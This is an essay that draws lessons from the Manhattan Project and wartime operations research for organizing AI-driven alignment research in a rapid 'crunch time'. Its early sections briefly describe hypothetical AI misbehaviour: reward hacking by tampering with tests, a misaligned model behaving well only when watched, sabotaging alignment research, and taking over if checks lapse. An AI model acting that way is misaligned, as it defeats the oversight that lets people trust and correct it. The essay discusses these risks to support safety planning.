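# Historical surge organizations as models for crunch-time alignment teams

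## What is crunch time, and why compare it with wartime research?

In discussions of AI safety, crunch time is the possibly short period when AI does much of the work of AI research and capabilities rise quickly towards dangerous levels. Several leading AI companies plan to respond by assigning large numbers of AI systems to safety research. To do that, a company would need a surge organization, meaning one built or expanded within months to solve an urgent problem by a deadline. Governments, armies and fire services have run surge organizations, and some did very well. It is less clear how much an AI company could learn from them, since most of its new workers would be copies of one program.

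### Alignment research and AI agents

Most of this safety research is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train an AI model rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They repeatedly adjust it towards outputs that score well, and then have to find out what it has learned. A model rewarded for code that passes a set of tests may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. Researchers call such tampering reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing the intended task. They worry even more that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developers' aims, might behave well only while somebody is watching, so that ordinary testing might never expose it.

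An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step work with tools, such as writing code and running experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how agents entered daily work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Between 2023 and 2025, staff asked chatbots for snippets of code and pasted them into a text editor. They then began using coding agents that could write and edit whole files. Agents now also run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments largely by itself.

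AI research suits agents better than most work does. It happens almost entirely on computers, and a good deal of it consists of outcome-gradable problems, meaning research problems whose solutions a computer can score automatically and reliably. Developers can train a model millions of times on a signal such as whether a program runs or crashes, which is one reason models became good at coding early. If agents come to do most AI research, better agents will build better agents. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

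AI already does part of the companies' research. Anthropic's own figure for September 2026 is that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). OpenAI's agents reportedly finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The research organization METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration (relayed in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

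### When crunch time begins

The phrase "crunch time" is older than these figures. In 2021 Eli Tyre considered a claim, already circulating, that most alignment work will happen in the last few years before very powerful AI arrives, and asked what people could do beforehand to equip those working on the problem then. Tyre used "crunch time" for this whole century and "final crunch time" for the last few months to few years before very powerful AI arrives. "Crunch time" has since come to mean roughly that final period.

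Ajeya Cotra gave crunch time a clearer starting point in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 20 October 2025. Cotra was then advising Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving. Cotra said crunch time starts when AI is rapidly accelerating AI research and development. Progress that people had expected over the next ten to thirty years might then arrive in a year or two, or even in six months. The AI systems of the first weeks might not be very dangerous, but their successors soon could be. In Cotra's example of a default course, it takes about twelve months to get from automated AI research to a superintelligence that nobody could control.

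Cotra agreed that nobody should wait for crunch time to use AI for safety research, but gave two reasons to plan around it. First, with a year left, work that takes three years to produce results would come too late. Second, AI systems in crunch time are, by definition, good at AI research, so a company can use them to fix their own weaknesses. A model that is poor at biology or moral philosophy could become much better at either if thousands of agents worked on training it.

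Some people think crunch time has already started. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, argues this from METR's findings and Anthropic's figures on automation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the same findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's contribution is the plausible cause. Cotra, who now works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. The size of the change is uncertain, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. People also still make many of the decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports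 that people there set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

So crunch time has no agreed start date, and we may only be able to date it afterwards. The forecasters' record is not encouraging. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose work on these questions other forecasters follow closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A company that waits for a clear signal before it starts preparing may find that crunch time has already begun.

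### Using each generation of AI to make the next one safe

Cotra says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have much the same safety plan, which is to give AI systems a growing share of the work of keeping AI safe as those systems improve. Some of the companies are clearer than others about expecting a distinct crunch time, but Cotra reads all of them as expecting AI to play a large role in making later AI safe. OpenAI explicitly lists help with alignment among its reasons for building an automated researcher.

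Under the plan, a company begins with the first models that can do useful research and are still weak enough to contain. Its staff do not yet know whether these models are aligned, so they use control techniques, which limit the damage a misaligned model could do, and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. With these precautions in place, the models help to align and control their successors. If that goes well, the successors do the same for the next generation. Cotra would also use the models' labour for other defences, such as finding and patching software flaws before attackers do and preparing for engineered pandemics, but called alignment the foundation of everything else.

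The plan seems odd at first because it relies on the source of the danger to remove the danger. Cotra defends it by arguing that people have often done this with general-purpose technologies. Cars let criminals carry out drive-by shootings and escape quickly, but the police got cars too. As Cotra granted, the comparison is limited, because nobody had to work out how to police cars within twelve months, and cars have no motives of their own.

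Alignment seemed to Wiblin like the worst possible job for an AI that people don't trust, since the AI might sabotage the research meant to restrain it, whereas defence against disease seemed safer to delegate. Cotra disagreed, because a misaligned AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have just as much reason to do bad work on biodefence. If Cotra is right, and the argument seems sound, then mistrust does not count against delegating alignment research in particular. It does mean that somebody has to check whatever the agents produce. The plan's central difficulty is that people who check everything become the bottleneck and lose the speed, but if they stop checking, they give a possibly misaligned system the means to take over.

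The plan also needs some luck with timing. There must be a window in which AI is already a great help to safety research and not yet beyond control, people must notice the window as it approaches, and it has to last at least six months or a year. If a model went from useful to vastly superhuman in days, there would be no surge to organize. Nor would there be much of one if AI systems became brilliant at making the next model learn faster and stayed poor at everything else. Cotra thinks this partly avoidable, because a large share of safety research closely resembles ordinary machine-learning research, where agents are already strong. (Cotra's guess at the likeliest failure is more mundane: the companies never move much of their AI labour to safety.)

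The plan is compatible with slowing down. Cotra would rather have the transition take ten or twenty years than one, and treats the plan as a way to use the time a slowdown provides. A pause is a matter of degree, because a company could put anything from none to all of its AI labour into further capabilities.

### Four precedents

If a company decides to go ahead, it has to turn a modest-sized safety team into an organization of thousands of agents within weeks. No company has a tested design for that, but people have solved parts of the problem before.

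The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs by 1945, is the standard example of scaling a laboratory. (The US Office of Scientific Research and Development, or OSRD, which directed most civilian war research from 1941, oversaw the early bomb work before the Army took it over.) Operations research, the scientific study of how an organization uses its existing equipment and people, developed during the same war, when small groups of scientists worked alongside military commanders. It is supposed to teach how to advise decisions. The incident command system, or ICS, grew out of the response to Californian wildfires in the 1970s as a standard set of roles, reporting lines and planning cycles for emergencies. The lesson people draw from it is how to coordinate responders, in part by limiting the span of control, the number of subordinates who report directly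 to one supervisor. The COVID-19 vaccine programmes are the example of compressing a development schedule. Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 US programme that funded and coordinated vaccine development and production, relied on at-risk investment, which means paying for a later stage, such as a factory, before the earlier stage has succeeded.

A company in crunch time would have all four jobs at once.

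### How to test an analogy

Famous successes are poor evidence when people cite them as a whole. The Manhattan Project had a large budget, secrecy, a forceful director, and a remote site full of brilliant physicists, so someone arguing for any one of these can point to it. To learn from such a case, one has to identify the mechanism that produced the result, list the conditions it needed, and check whether they hold in the new case.

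A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how the United States tried all of the many proposed separation methods side by side to improve its odds. This is the method of parallel approaches, which means pursuing several rival solutions at once because nobody knows which will work. If each of *n* approaches has a chance *p* of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With four approaches at 30% each (invented figures), that chance is 76%.

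The formula is useful only under three conditions. The sponsor must be able to pay for all four approaches. Somebody must be able to recognize a success, which was fairly easy with uranium because a plant either produces enriched material or doesn't. And the approaches must fail for different reasons. If they all succeed or fail on the same assumption, the chance of success stays at 30% however many there are.

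If copies of an AI model replace the rival teams, money may be no obstacle. But the copies share their training, so they are prone to correlated errors, which are mistakes that many workers make together because they share training, data or assumptions. A thousand copies therefore shouldn't be counted as a thousand independent attempts. Success can also be hard to recognize in alignment, because no test settles whether a model would stay honest if nobody were checking. Parallel approaches are still worth running where the agents differ in ways that matter and the results are clear.

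Conditions also differ in whether they were necessary or had alternatives. Ord's diagram of the requirements for the bomb shows both kinds. A country needed the basic physics, major political commitment and a working bomb design, but the design could use either uranium or plutonium. If AI research lacks a condition that was necessary, the comparison fails, though the lack may matter little if the condition had an alternative.

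Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if the physicists at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, had thought twice as fast, the bomb would not have come in half the time. This is because separating isotopes, which took about 60% of the whole budget by Ord's figures, was work for enormous plants. Anyone who expects faster thinking to shorten alignment research in proportion has to show that the research is short of thinking rather than computing power for experiments.

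Finding the mechanism requires comparing cases, and the atomic bomb is unusually well suited to this. All five major powers in the war tried to build one, which Ord considers something of a natural experiment. Britain was ahead of the United States on theory for a time but did not build a bomb during the war, so being ahead on theory cannot have been enough. The other precedents offer fewer such contrasts. All four were also chosen because they succeeded, and a method that looks decisive in a success may have been used just as much in a failure that nobody writes about.

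Ord advises treating the history of the bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land". It can warn of dangers and suggest approaches, but a newer technology may not follow the same course, and Ord doubts that even the bomb's development would end the same way twice. Writing in 2022, Ord noted that newer technologies were not being developed during a total war, were not weapons, and might be developed by companies instead of rival states. Ord hoped that these differences would spare AI an arms race. That hope now looks less realistic, since Cotra expects companies to be under pressure from competitors in crunch time. In this respect, AI development resembles the bomb's more closely than it did when Ord was writing.

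The comparison with wartime research is weaker for insider threats. The Manhattan Project had Soviet spies on its staff, but they wanted a working design to send home. A misaligned model working on alignment would have an incentive to make the research fail.

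## How did the Manhattan Project grow so fast?

The American atomic bomb programme spent about $15 million in its slow first three years. In September 1942 the Army engineer Leslie Groves took charge, and over the next three years the programme spent more than a hundred times as much. By June 1944 it employed a little over 125,000 people. Ord puts the total cost through August 1945 at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Most of this growth took place on building sites. The laboratories also grew quickly, but from a much smaller base, and money helped them less.

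### Mostly a construction project

Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the site of the isotope separation plants, accounted for 60% of the Manhattan Project's spending. Hanford in Washington State, which produced plutonium, accounted for another 20%. The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico received only 4%, and other research and development received another 4%. About two thirds of the spending went on building facilities rather than running them, and the labour was divided in much the same way. The project was therefore mostly a building programme, which limits its value as a model for scaling up research.

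The United States could afford the Manhattan Project because it was already spending so much on the war. The whole project cost as much as nine days of war spending. Even in 1944, its most expensive year, the project took only about 0.4% of GDP.

The project struggled to keep its workers. Ord counts about 220,000 person-years of labour but roughly 500,000 people who worked on the project at some point, because so many left over bad working conditions. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at well over 600,000 people. Either total implies that the average worker stayed for four or five months. A construction firm can tolerate that turnover if replacements learn the job quickly, but it would wreck most research groups.

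Ord divides the work into "insight" and "grind". Insight is sudden progress that highly talented people can make, such as a theoretical breakthrough. Grind is steady progress from large amounts of money or lower-skilled labour. Most tasks fall between the two, but the distinction explains why the budget is a poor measure of difficulty. The scientific work cost only 8% of the total, yet a shortage of scientists could have stopped the project, just as a shortage of uranium could have.

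No government could train many more elite physicists before the war ended. The United States already had many, thanks to its universities and the Jewish scientists Hitler had driven out of Europe, but radar and other war research needed physicists too. Ord cites an Atomic Heritage Foundation estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists across the country took part in the project. Some were close to irreplaceable. Ord thinks the plutonium bomb probably would not have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

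Los Alamos was short of staff from the start. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed it, planned with two colleagues for a scientific staff of about a hundred. According to the official history in *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the working population then doubled about every nine months. Most American scientists already had war work, and security rules kept the laboratory from sending its own recruiters to universities. Senior scientists were easier to find than junior ones, because the staff usually knew them and many were keen to come. When the draft took young scientists and technicians, the laboratory had to get them back as soldiers in an Army technical detachment.

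Much of the difficulty was mundane. During the first eight months the laboratory's Governing Board, made up of Oppenheimer and his senior staff, spent perhaps two thirds of its time on matters such as housing, transport and pay. It once had to rule on a request for a pickup truck. The laboratory could not promote anyone until its salary scale was approved in February 1944. Housing limited recruitment throughout. In late 1944 recruiters brought in 219 machinists, who had to leave their families behind and live in dormitories, and a third of them had left by January. The health group could not keep in touch with everyone doing technical work, and its records of radiation exposure became less accurate as the laboratory expanded.

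### Building several routes at once

Groves also had to order factories without knowing how big they should be. On 5 October 1942, he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate how much material one bomb would need. He expected an error of perhaps 25 or 50%, but they told him their estimate could be off by a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere from ten to a thousand guests (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

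In early 1942, no one knew which method of producing fissile material would work. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999) describes several groups pursuing different methods. Harold Urey's laboratory at Columbia worked on gaseous diffusion and centrifuges, Ernest Lawrence's at Berkeley on electromagnetic separation, and Arthur Compton's at Chicago on a reactor, then called a pile, to make plutonium. On 23 May, the committee overseeing the work compared the four methods. According to the Nuclear Museum, the committee could not identify a front-runner, so it recommended building pilot plants for all four and planning full production for each.

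James Conant, one of the programme's senior scientific administrators, had explained the reasoning that spring in a letter to Vannevar Bush, the head of OSRD. The methods looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays might make one six months or a year slower than another. Dropping a method early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Conant's argument depends on time being worth more than money. If the war had allowed a few more years, it would have made sense to do more basic research first and then build one plant.

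The project also overlapped the stages within each route, a practice engineers call concurrent engineering. By November 1942 its leaders had decided to skip the pilot phase and go straight from research to full-scale production. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December. On 28 December, according to *The Manhattan Project: Its Story*, President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and plutonium. The chemical company DuPont built a small test plant for plutonium at Oak Ridge, but it designed and built the Hanford plant at the same time, while scientists were still working out the chemistry.

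The table lists the main routes and Ord's cost figures for each route's plants. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* explains the principles behind the two uranium methods Groves first chose for production.

| Route | Principle | Outcome | Share of project cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Lighter uranium molecules pass through a porous barrier slightly faster | Main uranium plant, K-25 | 26% |
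| Electromagnetic separation | A magnetic field bends the path of lighter charged particles more | Uranium plant, Y-12 | 24% |
| Thermal diffusion | Lighter molecules drift towards the hotter side of a liquid | Late addition, S-50 | 1% |
| Centrifuge | Heavier molecules move outwards in a spinning cylinder | Abandoned during development | No production plant |
| Plutonium | A reactor turns uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists then extract | Hanford, plus the X-10 test plant | 21% |

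Abandoning the centrifuge looks like a mistake in hindsight. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made centrifuges work with fairly minor innovations, all based on existing engineering, and these were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord attributes the wartime failure to teams settling on a basic design too early and then only adjusting its details. The project spent about half its budget on enormous separation plants partly because nobody had found a better design for a much smaller machine. Running several methods in parallel protected the project if one failed, but it did not make the people working on each method rethink it.

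By the spring of 1944, neither gaseous diffusion nor electromagnetic separation had enriched uranium enough for a bomb. Meanwhile, the physicist Philip Abelson had continued to develop thermal diffusion for the Navy, outside the Manhattan Project. According to the Department of Energy, a review in early 1943 had favoured expanding Abelson's work but not replacing gaseous diffusion, which physicists understood better.

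In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using thermal diffusion to supply the other enrichment plants rather than compete with them. It could not enrich uranium to weapons grade, but it was efficient at the first small step. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. By February 1945 the production committee had worked out that the best sequence was thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. The gaseous diffusion plant's performance in April showed that the committee was right. Gosling credits much of the gain that winter to Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy at Oak Ridge, who coordinated the complicated schedule for feeding uranium from one plant to another.

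Until 1944, the project's leaders had treated the methods as competitors. Lenfle argues that later writers on research management did the same, and so saw the main decision as when to pick a winner. In 1944 Groves and Oppenheimer instead combined methods, added one that they had passed over, and moved staff between others. They could combine methods because every uranium plant made the same product at a different level of enrichment, so one plant's output could be the next one's input. Most rival research approaches don't fit together so easily. The uranium and plutonium programmes could not be chained in this way, and the project had to carry both through to the end.

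### Who was in charge, and who could know what

Groves had executive authority over the whole project, with Conant as his technical adviser. Oppenheimer ran the scientific work at Los Alamos and reported to Groves. The commanding officer of the surrounding Army post, who dealt with soldiers, living conditions and guards, also reported to Groves. Groves and Conant had expected to make the laboratory a military organization once the dangerous work of bomb assembly began, and to give its scientists the chance to become officers. They dropped the plan because the civilian arrangement was working.

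The Army post and the laboratory worked together with some friction. Most of the officers who ran the post did not know what the laboratory was for. In the first months they sometimes barred technical supervisors from new buildings that the Army's engineers had not yet formally accepted, and nobody could move even a shelf from its place in the original drawings. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the common purpose made these conflicts unimportant in the end. That may be right, but David Hawkins, who wrote the volume on the war years, had been the laboratory's liaison with the Army post.

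The most serious disagreement was over secrecy. The Army normally compartmentalized information, giving each person only what they needed for their own task. Many of the scientists had already worked under such rules on other war research, and they thought the rules would cripple a laboratory whose problems crossed several disciplines. As a compromise, the scientists could talk freely inside Los Alamos but accepted much tighter restrictions on contact with anyone outside. Groves made Oppenheimer responsible for security policy, which kept the Army from controlling what the scientists told one another.

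The clearest example of this was the Colloquium, a weekly meeting open to all staff with a scientific degree or equivalent training. Anyone who went regularly would know almost everything about the laboratory's problems and progress, which made the meeting the greatest security risk on the site. Hawkins and colleagues concede that it was also hard to justify on technical grounds alone, since staff got most of their detailed information from smaller meetings and written reports. It was meant to give people a sense of shared responsibility, and Groves accepted it because he thought it was good for morale. Speakers sometimes left out quantities or matters of mainly military interest.

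In return for this freedom, the scientists accepted restrictions on their private lives. Until the autumn of 1944 they could not travel beyond a limited area or meet outside acquaintances, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. From December 1943 official censors also read their mail. Many of the staff had asked for this after a rumour spread that somebody was already opening their letters in secret.

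Compartmentalization between the project's sites remained strict and did some damage. Los Alamos could exchange information with Chicago on chemistry, metallurgy and certain nuclear measurements, but not on the design of the production reactors. In the summer of 1943, Los Alamos received such vague and contradictory estimates of when uranium and plutonium would arrive that the Governing Board called sensible scheduling impossible. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the production plants at Oak Ridge until November. A review committee had also found that Los Alamos learned somewhat by accident that uranium hydride, then a candidate bomb material, existed.

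It is harder to say how much secrecy slowed the enemy. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish results showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists had wrongly rejected graphite, never discovered their error and had to depend on scarce heavy water. But Szilard's efforts did not keep the result secret, because Soviet physicists published it in an American journal in 1940. According to Ord, the countries that could have used it apparently failed to notice.

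### The plutonium crisis of 1944

Los Alamos began with a design that seemed fairly safe, the gun-type bomb, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of fissile material down a barrel into another. Together the pieces exceed the critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. If a stray neutron starts the reaction while the pieces are still coming together, the material heats up and expands before much of it has reacted, and the bomb fizzles.

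Premature detonation was more likely with plutonium than with uranium. Plutonium gives off alpha particles, which release neutrons when they strike light elements, so the chemists had to reduce some impurities to a few parts per million. The gun also had to fire faster than a uranium gun. This work was going well by the spring of 1944. Two plutonium guns arrived in March and passed their field tests, according to the Department of Energy, and the chemists were approaching their purity targets.

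Neutrons also came from spontaneous fission, in which some heavy nuclei split without being struck by a neutron. Purification could not remove this source. The first plutonium samples, made in a cyclotron at Berkeley, had a tolerably low rate of spontaneous fission. Inside a reactor, however, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits on its own much more often. The longer the material stays in the reactor, the more plutonium-240 it contains.

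The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium made in a reactor might have too high a rate of spontaneous fission for a gun-type bomb, and measurements at Los Alamos had also given physicists reason to expect this. In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from the test reactor at Oak Ridge, and its spontaneous fission rate was five times that of the earlier sample made in a cyclotron. Further measurements until July gave the same result. No gun the physicists could build would bring the pieces of plutonium together fast enough. Separating the two plutonium isotopes would have required another huge industrial plant, and there was no time to build one.

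On 17 July the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun. Lenfle points out that this left them with no working bomb for the plentiful plutonium they expected from Hanford, while the gun still suited uranium-235, which Oak Ridge was struggling to produce.

A small group had been working on an alternative, the implosion bomb, since the laboratory opened. Explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it inwards from all sides, which brings the material together much faster than a gun can. Seth Neddermeyer had argued for the idea in April 1943, when almost nobody else thought it superior to the gun. Von Neumann visited later that year and suggested that larger charges would produce higher speeds and a more efficient explosion. On 28 October the Governing Board decided to push the programme harder. Staff and equipment arrived slowly because the ordnance engineers were still organized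 around the gun.

By the summer of 1944 the implosion group had data, trained people and IBM machines running its calculations, but it did not yet have a working bomb. Photographs of test implosions showed jets of material shooting ahead of the rest, when the design needed an almost perfectly even collapse. The physicists had few established methods for solving such problems. *Experimenting in the Unknown*, by Gillier and Lenfle, identifies the main obstacles as a lack of theory, inadequate instruments and the lack of an existing organization for such work.

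Oppenheimer then rebuilt the laboratory around implosion. The Department of Energy places the reorganization in July, while Hawkins and colleagues date the new structure to August. Two new divisions took over the work on implosion. G Division, under Robert Bacher, studied its physics and designed the bomb's core. X Division, under Kistiakowsky, developed the explosives. William Parsons kept the ordnance division, which continued with the uranium gun and prepared both bombs for delivery. Experimental physicists who did not move to G Division formed a research division under Robert Wilson. Fermi arrived from Chicago in September to lead another division and oversee research and theory across the laboratory. The theoretical division kept its structure under Hans Bethe but assigned its groups to help particular experimental teams.

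Canceling the plutonium gun freed chemists and physicists for this work, but the laboratory still needed more scientists, so recruiters went to other Manhattan Project sites to find them. By the end of June 1945, the two main machine shops employed 446 men in two shifts.

The old system of meetings could not keep up. Oppenheimer had already replaced the overloaded Governing Board with separate administrative and technical boards, but the technical board soon proved inadequate too. Small committees drawn from several divisions took over its work. One had three members and dealt only with buying electric detonators. From March 1945 the "Cowpuncher" Committee directed the whole implosion programme and published a twice-monthly report on the progress of each group's experiments, the machine shops and the supply of parts.

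Oppenheimer kept open the option of returning to the plutonium gun. On 18 July he wrote to Groves that the new measurements might still have been misinterpreted. For the next month, therefore, the laboratory would wind down work on the gun so that it could restart with less than a month's delay, and would keep essential people and equipment. Later, when the schedule forced Los Alamos to settle on one implosion design, a group at the California Institute of Technology continued with a standby programme.

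In a new timetable on 7 August 1944, Groves promised the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945 and, if the experiments went well, implosion bombs in the second quarter of that year. Both men thought Germany might have surrendered by then. The laboratory probably froze the implosion design at the end of February 1945, and it tested the bomb successfully in the New Mexico desert on 16 July. Ord notes that the first uranium and plutonium bombs were finished within three days of each other, even though the uranium process had cost about three times as much as the plutonium process.

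Some of this was luck. Ord suggests that if physicists had foreseen the plutonium-240 problem at the outset, they might have given up on plutonium, although it turned out to be the cheaper route and produced more bombs. They were also lucky that somebody had started on implosion before they knew they would need it. A research team could do this deliberately by giving a small group enough people and equipment to develop an alternative while the favoured approach still seems to be working.

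## How did small teams of wartime scientists change military decisions within months?

At the end of March 1945, about 200 scientific officers were doing operations research for the Royal Air Force (RAF). The Manhattan Project had employed roughly 600 times as many people the summer before. The RAF's scientists advised commanders on how to use existing aircraft and weapons, and built almost nothing themselves. Commanders took some of this advice within months, but the best-known successes took longer, and owed more to other people, than their reputation suggests.

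### From radar to submarines

By July 1935 British experimenters could use radar to detect an aircraft 39 miles away, but someone still had to turn the detection into a course for a fighter pilot to fly. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), an official history, describes how a few RAF officers and one scientist, B. G. Dickins, began working on this problem at Biggin Hill in 1936. Within two years they had an interception technique, which Fighter Command later used in the Battle of Britain.

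The name "operational research" dates from the air exercises of 1938, when a small team from the Bawdsey radar station was studying how to combine erratic reports from several stations into a single track. The team also found that RAF staff with six months' practice read the radar screens better than the scientists did. The team was so useful that in 1939 Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, asked for a permanent section at headquarters.

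The physicist Patrick Blackett formed a research group at Anti-Aircraft Command in September 1940 and became scientific adviser to Coastal Command, the part of the RAF that hunted submarines and protected shipping, in March 1941. He gave a talk to senior naval staff that September, which led to a post at the Admiralty from 10 December, according to the catalogue entry for the Royal Society's *Scientists at the Operational Level*, the notes of the talk. Blackett's paper inspired the US Navy to set up its own group to study the submarine war. The Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945) dates that group's research from 1 April 1942, less than seven months after the talk. Hansard (1942) records that the British Army had seven sections at work in Britain and the Middle East by August.

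### Blackett's case for scientists at headquarters

Blackett's memorandum begins by noting that the evidence on how a weapon performed was in the operations room, in signals, track charts, combat reports and weather records. Because of secrecy, the services generally could not send this material to the laboratories that designed the weapons, so scientists who wanted to analyse it had to work in or near the operations room. The best officers could not do the analysis themselves because they were busy commanding, and few had any training in probability.

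Blackett hoped that numerical thinking would help the services avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion". He thought that merely collecting the figures was of enormous value, since operational staffs often did not know what their own forces were achieving. Interpreting the figures took more skill. In one of his examples, a technical department calculates that weapon A is 50% more efficient than weapon B, but in action B scores four successes and A only two. If crews used the two equally often and A really was 50% better, each success would have a 60% chance of being A's, and A would still get two or fewer of the six successes about 18% of the time. A commander who dropped A on this evidence would be reacting to noise.

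The scientists were to have no power of command. Morse and Kimball, two members of the US Navy group, explain why in their textbook *Methods of Operations Research* (1951). A commander has to decide on incomplete evidence and weigh things like morale and politics, which nobody can put into numbers. A scientist has to stay sceptical for longer than a commander can. In their experience, researchers who moved into executive posts became much less useful as researchers.

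Practitioners disagreed about whether to make recommendations. Morse and Kimball thought a report should usually give conclusions without recommendations. Harold Larnder, who ran the Coastal Command section from the end of 1942, told staff to make positive recommendations wherever they applied. He compared the section to a court jester because it could tell the commander things that nobody else could, and he warned staff not to abuse the privilege.

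Some evidence suggests that being at headquarters mattered. In 1943 the Fighter Command section moved briefly from headquarters at Stanmore to Garston, near Watford, and the Air Ministry history reports that its work soon fell below standard. At a meeting that nobody from its own section attended, Coastal Command decided to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace its depth charge, and the history calls the decision almost certainly a mistake. An older case also suggests that location mattered. The Naval Review's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* describes a mathematical analysis of convoy defence by Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life. The Admiralty printed it early in 1918, but nobody acted on it.

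### Measure, compare, change, measure again

The American group's work on searching for submarines shows the method most clearly. It began with a number called the operational sweep rate, the area of sea that one aircraft effectively searched in an hour:

sweep rate = (*C* × *A*) / (*N* × *T*)

Here *C* is the number of submarines sighted, *A* the area of the region, *N* the estimated number of submarines in it and *T* the hours flown. The analysts then calculated the theoretical rate. An aircraft that can see *R* miles to each side and flies at speed *v* covers 2*Rv* square miles an hour, or about 3,000 square miles an hour with a range of 10 miles and a speed of 150 knots. In most regions the actual rate was nearer 300.

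The analysts put the gap down partly to submarines staying submerged and partly to tired, poorly practised lookouts. But one region did worse than the others by a further factor of three, which neither cause could explain. When the analysts broke down its flying hours by distance from the coast, they found that crews spent three quarters of their time close inshore and less than 1% in the outermost zone, where an hour's flying was ten times as productive. Most sightings came from near the shore because nearly all the flying took place there. Planners had noticed the pattern in the sightings and might well have responded by sending even more aircraft inshore. After they moved some of the flying farther out, the submarines became warier, but an hour far out still produced about three times as many sightings as an hour inshore.

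The scientists had to keep measuring because the enemy adapted. In the Bay of Biscay, British aircraft reached a sweep rate of about 300 in the first half of 1942. Late that summer, the rate fell to about a fifth of its peak, once U-boats carried receivers that could detect the aircraft's radar. Coastal Command fitted a radar with a shorter wavelength, and by midsummer 1943 the rate had recovered. By autumn the Germans had a receiver that could detect the new radar, and the rate fell again.

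Analysis doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. British merchant ships carried anti-aircraft guns that shot down only about 4% of attacking aircraft, and for nearly a year people argued over whether to keep installing them. An analyst then pointed out that the guns' purpose was to protect the ships. Gunfire spoiled the attackers' aim, and ships that used their guns were less than half as likely to sink as ships that didn't.

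Morse and Kimball advised looking for big effects. When comparing very different options, they ignored differences smaller than a factor of about three, because the data could not support finer distinctions. They also thought a quick first survey of a new problem usually found the largest improvements. In *The heuristics of war*, the historian Thomas (2007) examined the claim that this work was simply scientific method applied to war, and found that Blackett and Morse both saw science as a creative act that depends on skill and judgement. A team that copied the formulas without the judgement would probably have chosen the wrong measure for the guns, the number of aircraft they shot down.

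### Depth charges and the submarines near the surface

An aircraft that attacked a visible U-boat had a 2 or 3% chance of destroying it in 1941 and about a 40% chance by 1944. The most famous piece of operations research concerns part of this improvement.

The depth at which a depth charge exploded was set before take-off, and in the first two years of the war Coastal Command generally chose 100 to 150 feet or used a one-second delay. The physicist E. J. Williams, of the Coastal Command section, analysed the attacks up to August 1941. In about 40% of them, the U-boat was still visible when the aircraft attacked or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. Williams estimated that such a U-boat was about ten times more valuable as a target than one that had been under for longer, because the crew knew where it was. But the standard 250-pound charge was lethal only within 15 to 20 feet,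 so one that exploded at 100 feet could not destroy a U-boat less than about 80 feet down. The deep settings suited submarines that crews could hardly ever hit and were too deep for those near the surface, which they had a much better chance of hitting.

The remedy was to set the charges to explode at about 25 feet. Morse and Kimball report that an analysis predicted this would at least triple the chance of success compared with a 50-foot setting. They say aircraft attacks became more than twice as effective within a few months of the change, a large gain with no substantial change in equipment.

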